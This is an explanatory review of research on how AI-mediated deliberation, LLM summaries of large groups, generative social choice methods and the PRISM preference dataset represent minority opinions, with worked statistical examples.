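Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revised statements. The second figure has a standard error of 0.03, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.42, so the rise is probably real but could be very small.

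On average, the first draft already gave the minority weight in proportion to its size, and revision gave it more. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's views. That is plausible, but these weights come from the main cohorts, not from the experiment that withheld criticisms, so some of the increase could come from redrafting regardless of what the members wrote.

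The measure is also rough. The positions of participants' written opinions on the scale correlated with their own ratings at r = 0.64, so the scale accounted for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. A larger problem is that a vague statement probably lands near the middle of the scale. In a group that mostly agrees with a proposal, vagueness would move the statement towards the opponents and raise their measured weight, even if the text contained none of their arguments. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect in their 2026 follow-up, because common ground often involves new ideas and not just a blend of the old ones.

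*habermas machine*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, works through a case of this kind from the study's supplement, in which a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first draft mainly opposed compulsory voting and proposed that the government encourage turnout in other ways, which no participant had suggested. Placing the draft on a scale between yes and no doesn't show whether this proposal addressed the reasons of those who wanted compulsory voting. The revisions changed only minor details, and one of the five participants still dissented at the end. However, that person had stopped taking part by the second phase, so the case is a poor test of the criticism round.

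An average weight can also obscure which objections succeed. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the system tended to disregard unusual criticisms. This is compatible with the rise to 0.36 if the system took up objections that several people shared but not those raised by only one person.

### Opinions moved towards the majority

The revised statements moved towards the minority view, but participants' own opinions tended to move towards the majority. Group members disagreed at the start in 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main cohorts. The majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

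This asymmetry is stronger than it looks. If everyone who had taken a side were equally likely to switch, the minority would tend to grow, because the majority has more people who could switch.

The researchers also tracked the gap between the percentage of a group that agreed with a proposal and the percentage that disagreed, which widened by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching sides changes the gap by 40 points, so the average shift equals one person switching to the majority in every fifth round. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

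Learning what other people thought does not seem to be enough to cause this. Another 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their groups became no more united. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements also did not shift further towards the majority (p = 0.37), which counts against simple repetition as the cause. Tessler and colleagues add in their 2026 follow-up that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

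None of this shows whether the dissenters were persuaded or merely gave way, because they would give the same ratings in either case. Flechtner (2026) makes a related objection in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calling the Habermas Machine result "underdetermined" because people may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the system may have found wording that everybody could accept.

He proposes the Deliberative Reason Index as a test that could help separate these. Before and after deliberation, participants rate a list of considerations about the topic and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate, then take the difference between the two correlations.

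DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs)

If two people's considerations correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at −0.2, the gap is 1 and the score is −1. If both correlations are 0.1, the gap is 0 and the score is 1, the maximum, even though the two people agree on very little. A rise in the index would show that people's policy choices had become more consistent with their reasons, and it could happen without any dissenters switching sides. The index is therefore a useful complement to endorsement, which rises with agreement however it comes about.

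### What outside judges saw

The system appears to do less well on minority views in the comparison with human mediators than in the analysis of embeddings. Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a large bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time.

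A separate set of 155 people then judged the statements. They rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and slightly better at capturing the majority's view. There was no statistically significant difference in their ratings for including the minority's view or summarising the opinions fairly.

This experiment had no criticism round, so the judges compared only first drafts, and their verdict is consistent with a later gain for minorities. The experiment also did not compare the revised statements with those of a human who had read the same criticisms, and a human might have used the criticisms just as well. In an exploratory analysis, the group's opinions converged to a similar degree when the human's statement beat the AI's, so the benefit may come from having any mediator who consults people privately.

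### Two samples with similar results

Most participants, including the 2,473 whose data trained the system, were a convenience sample from a crowdwork platform. Tessler and colleagues checked in two ways whether this mattered.

First, the researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, used a stratified lottery to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants discussed nine questions online in three weekly one-hour sessions. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as the crowdworkers had and also preferred the revised versions, and their groups became more united.

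Second, the researchers reweighted the crowdwork data by propensity, and the results were again similar. This method generally uses recorded attributes to estimate how likely each kind of person was to be in the sample, then gives more weight to the less likely kinds. Like the simpler weighting described earlier, it assumes that people on the platform think like people with the same attributes who never joined. The 200-person sample relies less on that assumption, although people who accept an invitation to an assembly may also be unusual.

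*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but the researchers recruited only 200 of them (3.5%) to match the population.

The agreement between the samples is good evidence that British people outside the crowdwork pool can also use the system, like what it writes and converge in their views. It is not evidence that the two samples would produce the same statements. The better the system adapts its statements to the participants, the less reliably similar ratings indicate similar content. Suppose most crowdworkers want to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, while most of the representative sample want the opposite. The system could write opposite statements for the two groups and earn an average rating of 6 out of 7 from both.

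The *Science* article compares the two samples on endorsement and agreement, so it does not show whether their statements took different positions. Researchers could test this by putting the same questions to both samples and comparing the resulting statements. They could also show each sample the statements written for the other, much as the excluded members in 2022 rated statements written without their opinions.

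The assembly's views shifted on some questions. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The shifts could have come from the participants' reasoning or from a slant in the system, and because every group used the Habermas Machine, the assembly had no comparison group to separate the two. The asylum result therefore does not show on its own that the British public would favour easier asylum after reflection.

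The researchers tested whether a slant in the statements influenced the groups' opinions. Groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" than their own median opinion did not shift significantly further in that direction. The estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.25, too wide to rule out some influence.

Even if a panel is perfectly representative, the small groups within it won't all be. A minority that makes up 3% of the population would have about six members on the panel of 200. If the organisers divide the panel into groups of five at random, the chance that a given group contains at least one of the six is about 14%. Roughly six groups out of seven would have nobody from that minority to write an opinion or criticise the draft.

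The original sample could also matter through the reward model, whose predictions of people's preferences serve as their votes in the simulated election. If it predicts some people's preferences badly, their simulated votes will be wrong. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that over-65s were under-represented in the training sample and warn that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The similar result among the 200 suggests that the system tolerates some imbalance, but a good average could hide poor predictions for the oldest participants. The researchers call for tests on specific subgroups and suggest showing people the model's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes.

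### Objecting to more than the draft

Participants could criticise the statements but did not choose the questions. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) points out that a language model generated the questions and the designers then screened them. He argues that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. For example, a participant might think that a debate about fining non-voters misses the real reasons for low turnout. They can say so in a criticism, but the system is still designed to write a statement that the group will endorse.

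Some critics doubt that deliberation should aim at agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, who does not say that deliberation should aim at consensus. The designers reply in the *Science* article that a statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without sharing every view in it. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes high endorsement harder to interpret, because a dissenter who rates a statement 5 out of 7 could mean "I agree" or "you have described our disagreement fairly".

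Trust in the machine could also inflate the ratings. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. A participant who assumes the algorithm is neutral may not realise that its election gives mild and strong preferences equal weight.

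Henrik Skaug Sætra, in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, objects that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other. He thinks much of what deliberation achieves comes from friction between people. The private design removes that friction, which may help a shy dissenter to be frank. But the majority never reads the dissenter's criticism, only a text that may or may not reflect it.

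An experiment from South Korea suggests that relaying a person's private messages through an AI can make them feel less safe speaking up. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 96 people in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior member who held the minority view. In one version, an AI paraphrased the junior member's private messages and posted them among its own arguments to hide who had written them. The junior members took part more, but they felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied.

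The setting differs from the Habermas Machine's, where members are equals and the criticisms go to the system that writes the statement. Still, the result is a reason to ask dissenters whether they felt heard, and to measure how far the statement moved towards their views.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) moves the use of AI to before the discussion. 1,173 people debated a policy directly with each other by text, in groups of three. Beforehand, some had examined their own views with an AI's help, while others had reflected without it or watched an irrelevant video. The researchers made sure that every group had at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy. The Habermas Machine's criticism round has no such safeguard, so if everyone in a group happens to agree, nobody is there to object on behalf of the other side.

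*Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation itself to AI representatives. It does so because participants in systems like the Habermas Machine must still read, write and return as the discussion moves on, so their limited attention restricts how much they can take part.

The drawback is that a person's objection now depends on how well an AI represents them. Flechtner reports on 1,320 simulated deliberations between AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of views that the human participants had. Telling the agents to adopt different personas, based on real participants' survey answers, raised the diversity above the human level, but the agents still did not deliberate as people had. The agents' underlying considerations converged while their policy preferences hardly moved, whereas in the human assemblies policy preferences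 converged more than considerations did.

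## Minority opinions in AI summaries of large groups

In a group of five, each member can read a draft statement and object to it, but this is impractical with thousands of people. Between July and October 2025, the European Commission received 4,325 responses to its consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. *Traceable by Design* (2026) presents a system that uses language models to extract evidence from those responses. A 300-word summary of them would have about one word for every 14 responses, so even if the model receives every response, its summary can leave some opinions out.

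Checking who took part can't show whether a summary leaves out a minority opinion. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) separates fairness to demographic groups from coverage of opinions, since a summary can draw on every group and still drop a view. It also cites earlier work in which systems suppressed minority views while producing semantically similar summaries, so a general similarity check may miss the omission.

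### Asking people whether a summary reflects their view

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a large test of such summaries. Five of the ten questions had two clear sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and the other five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, the researchers recruited a separate group of 300 US residents through Prolific, aiming for a representative sample. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) then produced 750 summaries, each covering a subset of the opinions.

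The researchers recruited another 4,500 people to rate the summaries, six for each summary, and did not ask the people who wrote these opinions to rate them. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how far it reflected their perspective, how informative and how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. These ratings show whether a summary covers the views of people like the contributors, but not whether the contributors could find their own opinions in it.

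To fill that gap, the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the responses. Given a question, a person's opinion and a summary, it predicts that person's four scores. The researchers used it to score summaries by 18 models, predicting the scores of every person whose opinion the summarizing model had received. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' overall averages ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622. Scores rose as a model received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

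DeliberationJudge's predictions of how well a summary represented someone matched people's own ratings more closely than general-purpose models' predictions did, but they were still imprecise. They correlated with the ratings at r = 0.50, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. On two topics outside its training data, the rank correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20.

### Two ways of being in a minority

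For a case study on minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact on the US and the other on how AI had changed the participant's life. The models summarised all 1,000 responses to a question at once, and DeliberationJudge predicted how well each summary represented each person.

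The researchers defined a minority in two ways. In one, participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who answered "yes" counted as the minority, and those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" counted as everyone else.

The other was statistical. The researchers converted each response into an embedding and calculated its local outlier factor (LOF) from its 20 nearest neighbours:

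LOF(x) = average, over the neighbours y, of (density around y / density around x)

A response is in a dense region when its neighbours are close to it. A typical response has a local outlier factor (LOF) near 1. If its neighbours are in regions twice as dense as its own, its LOF is 2. The researchers labelled the 10% of responses with the highest LOF as outliers.

Both minorities scored lower than everyone else for how well the summaries represented them.

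| Definition of minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says their view differs from most people's | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 | Unsure what tariffs will do and wants more data |
| Statistical outlier | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average | Uses AI for help with brewing kombucha |

These gaps are larger than they look, because one point on the 1-to-5 rating scale equals only 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale. The largest gap is therefore about 0.64 rating points, and the outliers' gaps are between a quarter and a third of a point.

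The two definitions identify mostly different people. The number of people in both groups, divided by the number in either, was 0.09 for tariffs and just under 0.10 for AI. Two unrelated groups that each contained a tenth of the participants would have a ratio of about 0.05 by chance. A developer who checks that summaries cover unusual arguments therefore learns little about how those summaries represent people who feel outnumbered.

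In the Habermas Machine study, "minority" meant the less popular side of an argument, and neither definition identifies that side. People can be wrong about what others think, and the participant who wanted more data on tariffs had a fairly common view. For the tariff question, the researchers also looked for outliers separately among supporters, opponents and neutral participants, so an outlier there is someone with unusual reasons, who may well be on the larger side. The case study therefore doesn't show whether the summaries gave too little weight to the side with fewer supporters.

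Some omissions are also reasonable. A short summary of how AI has changed 1,000 lives can leave out a mention of kombucha. It is harder to justify leaving out the participant who talks to an AI about post-traumatic stress because they feel alone, but an average gap gives both omissions the same weight.

### Whether the summaries or the judge caused the gap

As a check, the researchers formed random groups of the same size as the outlier groups. These had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. Across all ten original questions, the outliers' gap averaged 0.036 and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model.

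This control does not rule out a bias in DeliberationJudge itself. If it gives low scores to unusual opinions because it saw few of them in training, it will find a gap in any summary, however good. That could explain why the results were similar across 18 models ranging from GPT-5 to one with 0.6 billion parameters, but so could a bias that all the models share. Asking people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries themselves would help to separate the two explanations.

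The instructions also affect the results. The researchers asked the models for "an overall summary of the comments" without asking them to preserve rare views, so the gaps reflect the models' default behaviour. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* mentions a strategy in which the model first works out how common each opinion is. This can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models but is less reliable in small ones.

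Giving every opinion equal space could also mislead readers. Under one version of the instructions for an AI judge in *WARP* (2026), an answer is misleading if it gives equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority. On this view, an answer should make clear how common each opinion is.

### Publishing several statements

A single summary has to blend differing opinions or choose between them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes publishing a short list of statements, which may contradict one another. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants, so in a list of five, a view held by 60% of them should get about three statements.

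Their guarantee, called balanced justified representation, applies to n people and k statements. The method matches each statement with n/k people, give or take rounding. The list fails if there is a group of people, an alternative statement and a rating level t for which all of the following hold:

- the group has at least n/k members;
- every member would rate the alternative at t or higher;
- every member rates their own matched statement below t.

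The alternative can be any statement that somebody could write, including one that nobody has thought of yet.

With 100 people and five statements, n/k is 20. The method looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or higher. At the start of the first round that sets any of them aside, all 20 are still waiting, so the method could choose their statement, which has a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The statement it does choose must have a 20th-highest rating at least as high. Everyone set aside in that round, including at least one of the 20, therefore rates the chosen statement at 5 or higher. So the list can't consist only of statements that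 all 20 rate below 5.

The list meets the condition if it serves just one of the 20 people well. If they think alike, a statement that suits one of them suits them all, but if they agree on little besides the alternative statement, the list could leave the other 19 worse off than that statement would.

A group of ten like-minded people has no such protection. Suppose 90 people favour a policy and ten oppose it. The first four rounds can set aside 80 supporters, leaving ten people from each side. The method then looks for a statement that the least satisfied of these 20 can accept, so the opponents get a compromise at best. A list of five statements that all favour the policy would also satisfy the guarantee. Protecting a group of ten requires a list of ten statements, and protecting a 3% minority requires 34.

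### A test on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion, using 100 US residents recruited through Prolific to match the population on gender and 2020 vote. The participants described their views at length. GPT-4o then drafted statements for clusters of similar people and predicted how each participant would rate them. In tests against real ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, its predictions were off by 0.93 on average.

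Three of the five final statements supported broadly legal abortion in very similar words. Another opposed abortion in most cases. The last accepted it after rape or incest or when the mother's life was in danger, and called for more education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels, and only one chose a level below "well".

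Most of that good result may come from having five statements rather than from the method. The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the responses and simply asked it for five statements. With the same kind of matching, 78 people chose one of the top two levels and three chose a level below "well".

The method's advantage was clearer when the researchers looked for neglected groups, meaning people who would all give a statement from the rival list a certain rating while rating their own matched statement lower. The largest such group had five members for the method's list and nine for the simpler one. Both groups are well short of the 20 members needed to break the guarantee, though the search covered only the ten statements that people had rated.

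The list's five statements also left out the view that best fitted about eight of the original 100 participants: that abortion should be allowed in the first trimester and restricted afterwards. Eight people are too few for the guarantee to cover. The simpler list did include a statement proposing a time limit, because it had not used three places on near-duplicates. It is therefore better for finding out that this view exists, although the method's list is better for judging how common each view is.

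### Imperfect predictions and unequal lengths

The guarantee assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In a follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved that the guarantee for a modified method weakens gradually as errors grow. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the best achievable support, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 to be covered. If its predicted ratings can be off by one point in either direction, the list may leave a whole group up to two points below the promised level.

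They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words, so that a small group can have a short statement. If nine people are on one side and one is on the other, two statements of equal length would mislead the reader, so their rule gives the nine people 90% of the words. Their system scored higher than four alternatives on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, but the scores came from GPT-4o rather than from the people who wrote the texts.

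A simpler option is to select from what participants have already written. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares selection rules using data from US discussions about protest on Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on one another's. Each participant votes on only a few opinions, a difficulty that *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) highlights for such platforms. A model had therefore filled in the missing votes.

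Hafid and colleagues counted people as unrepresented if they approved of none of the selected opinions. On the most divisive questions, selecting the opinions with the most approvals did no better than selecting at random, presumably because the same people approved of most of the selected opinions. Rules that aim for proportional representation left far fewer people unrepresented when very few opinions were selected. But even these rules can ignore an original opinion that hardly anybody shares.

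### From a list to a decision

A list of statements records disagreement without settling it. That may be enough when a user asks a chatbot about compulsory military service, because the reply can set out several positions, but it isn't enough for a rule about the chatbot's own behaviour. Fish and colleagues had earlier used their approach to produce five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. A developer could learn a lot from such a list but would still have to decide whether the chatbot should remember a user's politics. If the developer follows the most popular statement, including the minority's view in the list has no effect on the rule.

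The same difficulty arises when a model has to combine several views in one reply. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proposal for chatbots to consult simulated people before answering contentious questions. The method might, for example, select ten simulated people out of 1,000 so that the ten proportionally represent everyone's views on that question. The paper leaves merging the ten responses into a final answer to future work. A minority's view could be represented among the ten and then be lost in the merging, much as opinions seem to have been lost in the 2025 summaries.

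Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, return to a single statement but give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives:

share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − (group's share of the population)

A group with 30% of the people can block an option only if it agrees on more than 70% of the alternatives, and a group with 10% needs to agree on more than 90%. Small groups can therefore block only what they like least, but there is no minimum group size like the 20 people in the abortion test.

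Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method used in the Habermas Machine selects it. Under the proportional veto, the minority can block it if they make up more than 1% of the population, because they all prefer the other 99 statements.

This protection depends on which statements the model tends to write. If a fifth of its drafts insulted a minority that made up 10% of the population, that minority would prefer only the other 80% to an insulting draft, and could no longer block the insults. Chooi and colleagues therefore warn that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people, so they have not yet shown that a real minority would accept the statements it selects.

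## The PRISM dataset: how the choice of raters changes which model wins

A developer's choice of model affects every conversation its users have. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied how that choice depends on who makes it. They collected ratings of 21 language models from people born in 75 countries, then simulated a small panel choosing one model for everyone else.

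### Who took part

The 1,500 participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with the models in November and December 2023. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four randomly chosen models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The participant then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

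Each rating comes with a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can leave out any group and recalculate the results. The data cover only English speakers who work on Prolific. About 65% of the participants were White, 59% had a degree and 7% were 65 or over.

The researchers opened 300 places each in the UK and the US, and Prolific matched the participants to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran separate studies by country so that the countries with the most Prolific members would not take most of the places. They could still recruit only Prolific members, and all 6,584 eligible members in Africa lived in South Africa.

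Even the census-matched samples did not quite match the census. Prolific matched each attribute separately, so a sample could have the right number of women and the right number of Black people but too few Black women. If a place took too long to fill, as can happen with places for over-65s, Prolific gave it to someone from another group. Cyberattacks also interrupted some participants, who came back after other people had taken their places. The US sample grew to 386 people and the UK sample to 341.

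Kirk and colleagues tried to make their samples more representative by selecting people to match census proportions for each combination of age, gender and ethnicity. That left 230 people in the US and 243 in the UK, with some groups still up to about 7 percentage points too large or too small. The UK sample had too few people over 65, while the US sample had too many White people and too few in a combined category that was mostly Hispanic. The researchers did not match anyone on education, income or politics, and they note that shrinking the samples made them less reliable on everything outside the three matched attributes.

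### How the rankings moved

To rank the models, the researchers treated two models' answers to the same opening message as a match, with a tie if their scores were within five points of each other. They then scored each model by the share of time that a random walk between the models would spend on it in the long run. At each step, the walk moves from the current model to a randomly chosen challenger with a probability equal to the share of their matches that the challenger wins.

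The models' ranking changed depending on whose ratings were included. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall. Meta's Llama 7B ranked seven places lower than overall among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, ranked seven places higher among those from Africa.

Some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole dataset, the top ten models were almost tied. PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, so a model's rank could differ by several places between continents even if people's preferences did not.

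The subject of the conversation also affected which models did well. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Groups also tended to raise different subjects. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender. So a group might favour a model because its members judge the same answers differently from other people, or because they ask about subjects the model handles well.

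### Letting a panel choose for everyone else

The ideal experiment would train a separate model on each panel's judgements and then ask other people how they liked it. Later researchers did retrain a model on PRISM with a panel selected by lottery, but Kirk and colleagues let each panel choose from the 21 existing models. The procedure had four steps:

1. Draw a panel from the US participants.
2. Average the panel's ratings of each model and choose the model with the highest average.
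3. Calculate how a wider population rated that model, on average.
4. Repeat with new panels to find the range of results that this way of drawing a panel produces.

The researchers compared seven ways of drawing the panel. Four took 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample. The other three took 100 people from only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. The researchers measured satisfaction in four populations: the whole US sample, people who were not male, people who were not white, and people under 45.

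They also measured satisfaction by how often people rated the chosen model highest when it was among the answers they saw. For this version, the panels picked the model that did best on the same measure. This measure doesn't depend on a score of 70 meaning the same thing to everyone.

The researchers compared the ranges of results using first-order stochastic dominance. One way of drawing a panel dominates another if, for every level of satisfaction, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose representative panels have a 90% chance of an average rating of at least 60 and a 50% chance of at least 65, while all-male panels have chances of 80% and 40%. If the same holds at every other level, representative panels dominate. Anyone who wants the population to be satisfied should then prefer them, whether cautious or inclined to gamble. If all-male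 panels were more likely to reach 70, neither would dominate, and the choice would depend on one's attitude to risk. Dominance does not measure the size of the advantage, which could be tiny at every level.

Larger representative panels appeared to dominate smaller ones. For the US population as a whole, representative panels of 100 also dominated panels of 100 men. Drawing the panel from a single group tended to lower the satisfaction of people outside that group.

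### Why small panels make mistakes

A panel can choose badly even if it is a perfectly fair sample. Suppose 55% of the population prefer model A and 45% prefer model B, so A is the better choice by majority. A random panel of n people votes, and a coin toss settles any tie. If X is the number of votes for A, then

P(panel picks B) = P(X < n/2) + ½ × P(X = n/2)

With ten people, there is a 26.2% chance that B wins outright and a 23.4% chance of a tie. Half of the ties go to B, so the panel picks the less popular model about 38% of the time. This falls to about 16% with 100 people and below 0.1% with 1,000. When the panel picks B, 55% of people get the model they like less, instead of 45%.

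The PRISM panels had a harder task, because they had to choose among 21 models and the average participant had rated only 14 of them. Each model had ratings from only about six people in a panel of ten, and from about 63 in a panel of 100. A mediocre model could win in a small panel because a few people happened to have good conversations with it.

### The panel of white people

Contrary to the general pattern, panels of 100 white people appeared to dominate representative panels of 100 for the US population as a whole. But non-white people were worse off when the white panels chose the model.

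Chance error can explain how an unrepresentative panel serves the whole population better than a representative panel of the same size. Suppose 70% of a population is white. White people rate model A 70 and model B 60 on average, while non-white people rate A 50 and B 65. Model A is then better on average for the whole population, with a score of 64 against 61.5 for B.

Suppose also that within each group, the gap between a person's two ratings varies around the group's average with a standard deviation of 25 points. For a representative panel of 100 people, the true gap is 2.5 points and the standard error is 2.75, so the panel picks B by mistake about 18% of the time. For a white panel of the same size, the true gap is 10 points and the standard error is 2.5, so the panel almost never picks B.

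| Panel of 100 | Chance of picking A | Average rating, everyone | Average rating, white people | Average rating, non-white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 82% | 63.5 | 68.2 | 52.7 |
| White only | over 99.9% | 64.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 |

The white panel is better for the population on average because it picks the majority's favourite model more reliably. Non-white people are worse off with it, because they could get the model they preferred only when the representative panel failed to pick the majority's favourite.

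In this example the representative panel still picks A more than four times out of five. Adding non-white people to the panel helps them only a little, because they are a minority and the panel chooses by average rating. A developer who wanted to protect them would also need a different rule for combining the ratings, such as the Rawlsian rule applied to group averages. That rule would pick B, because B's lowest group average is 60 and A's is 50. The developer would also need enough non-white people on the panel to measure their average accurately.

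### No model satisfied a majority

Whichever model a panel chose, many people would have preferred a different one. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared alongside three others, people had, on average, a 45% chance of rating it highest, compared with 25% if all models were equally popular. The chance that somebody would prefer it to all 20 rivals can only be lower.

A better panel can find the single model that suits people best on average, but it can't remove their disagreement. To satisfy most of the people that model doesn't suit, a developer would have to offer several models or let people adjust the one they have.

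### How far the welfare results can be trusted

Kirk and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis in the UK, when they used the second measure of satisfaction and when they filled in missing ratings with statistical estimates. These checks make it less likely that the pattern is specific to one country or results from differences in how people use the slider or which models they saw.

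Small subgroups are a more serious problem. The rebalanced US sample had only 230 people, so its non-white participants were a small group of Prolific members who may differ from non-white Americans in general in ways the study did not record. Kirk and colleagues warn that some of the differences between panels could be noise from such small groups. They also could not tell whether the panels chose differently because their members had different tastes or because those members had talked about different things.

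The design also favours large representative panels. The researchers drew each panel from the same participants whose satisfaction they then measured, so a large enough panel is bound to find the model those participants rate highest. In practice, a panel has to choose for people who never rated anything. The panels could also only pick from models that companies had already trained, so the experiment does not show how much damage a narrow panel would do if its judgements were used to train a model.

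### When raters disagree with themselves

A result can change because the panel is too small, because groups want different things, or because the same person gives different ratings to the same answer.

In 44 cases in PRISM, two or more models gave identical answers to a participant's message. The participant's ratings of those answers differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1 point. In 40 other cases, different people sent the same message and received the same answer, and the average gap between the highest and lowest rating was 35.4 points. When a model replied "yes" to "Does God exist?", three people rated the answer 71, 17 and 17. Imprecise use of the slider has much too small an effect to explain why people disagree, and in these cases the subject of the conversation can't explain it either.

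Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked more widely for instability in the same dataset. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 of the most closely matched inconsistent cases by hand. They judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference, mostly because there was nothing in the answer to have a preference about. That proportion can't be applied to PRISM ratings as a whole, because all 44 cases were selected from the inconsistent ones.

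Some of these cases may reflect careless rating more than changes of mind. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model side by side, which could be identical. A person who scores identical answers 100 and 50 has probably not read both.

Random instability of this kind is a problem for small panels, but it tends to cancel out in large ones. It doesn't cancel if something pushes many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could do this. People who label distressing material for hours, under the same employer and the same targets, may all begin to reward a different kind of answer. The data then record an average over the raters' states:

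p̄ = Σ (share of judgements made in state s) × (chance of preferring A in state s)

If raters prefer A 55% of the time when rested and 45% when exhausted, and they make 60% of their judgements while exhausted, then the overall preference for A, p̄, is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 45% = 49%, and A loses the majority it has among rested raters. Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't correct this, even if the panel matches the population's demographics perfectly.

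Shared conditions can also make a large panel less informative than it looks. If the judgements of n raters have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 raters provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the effect.

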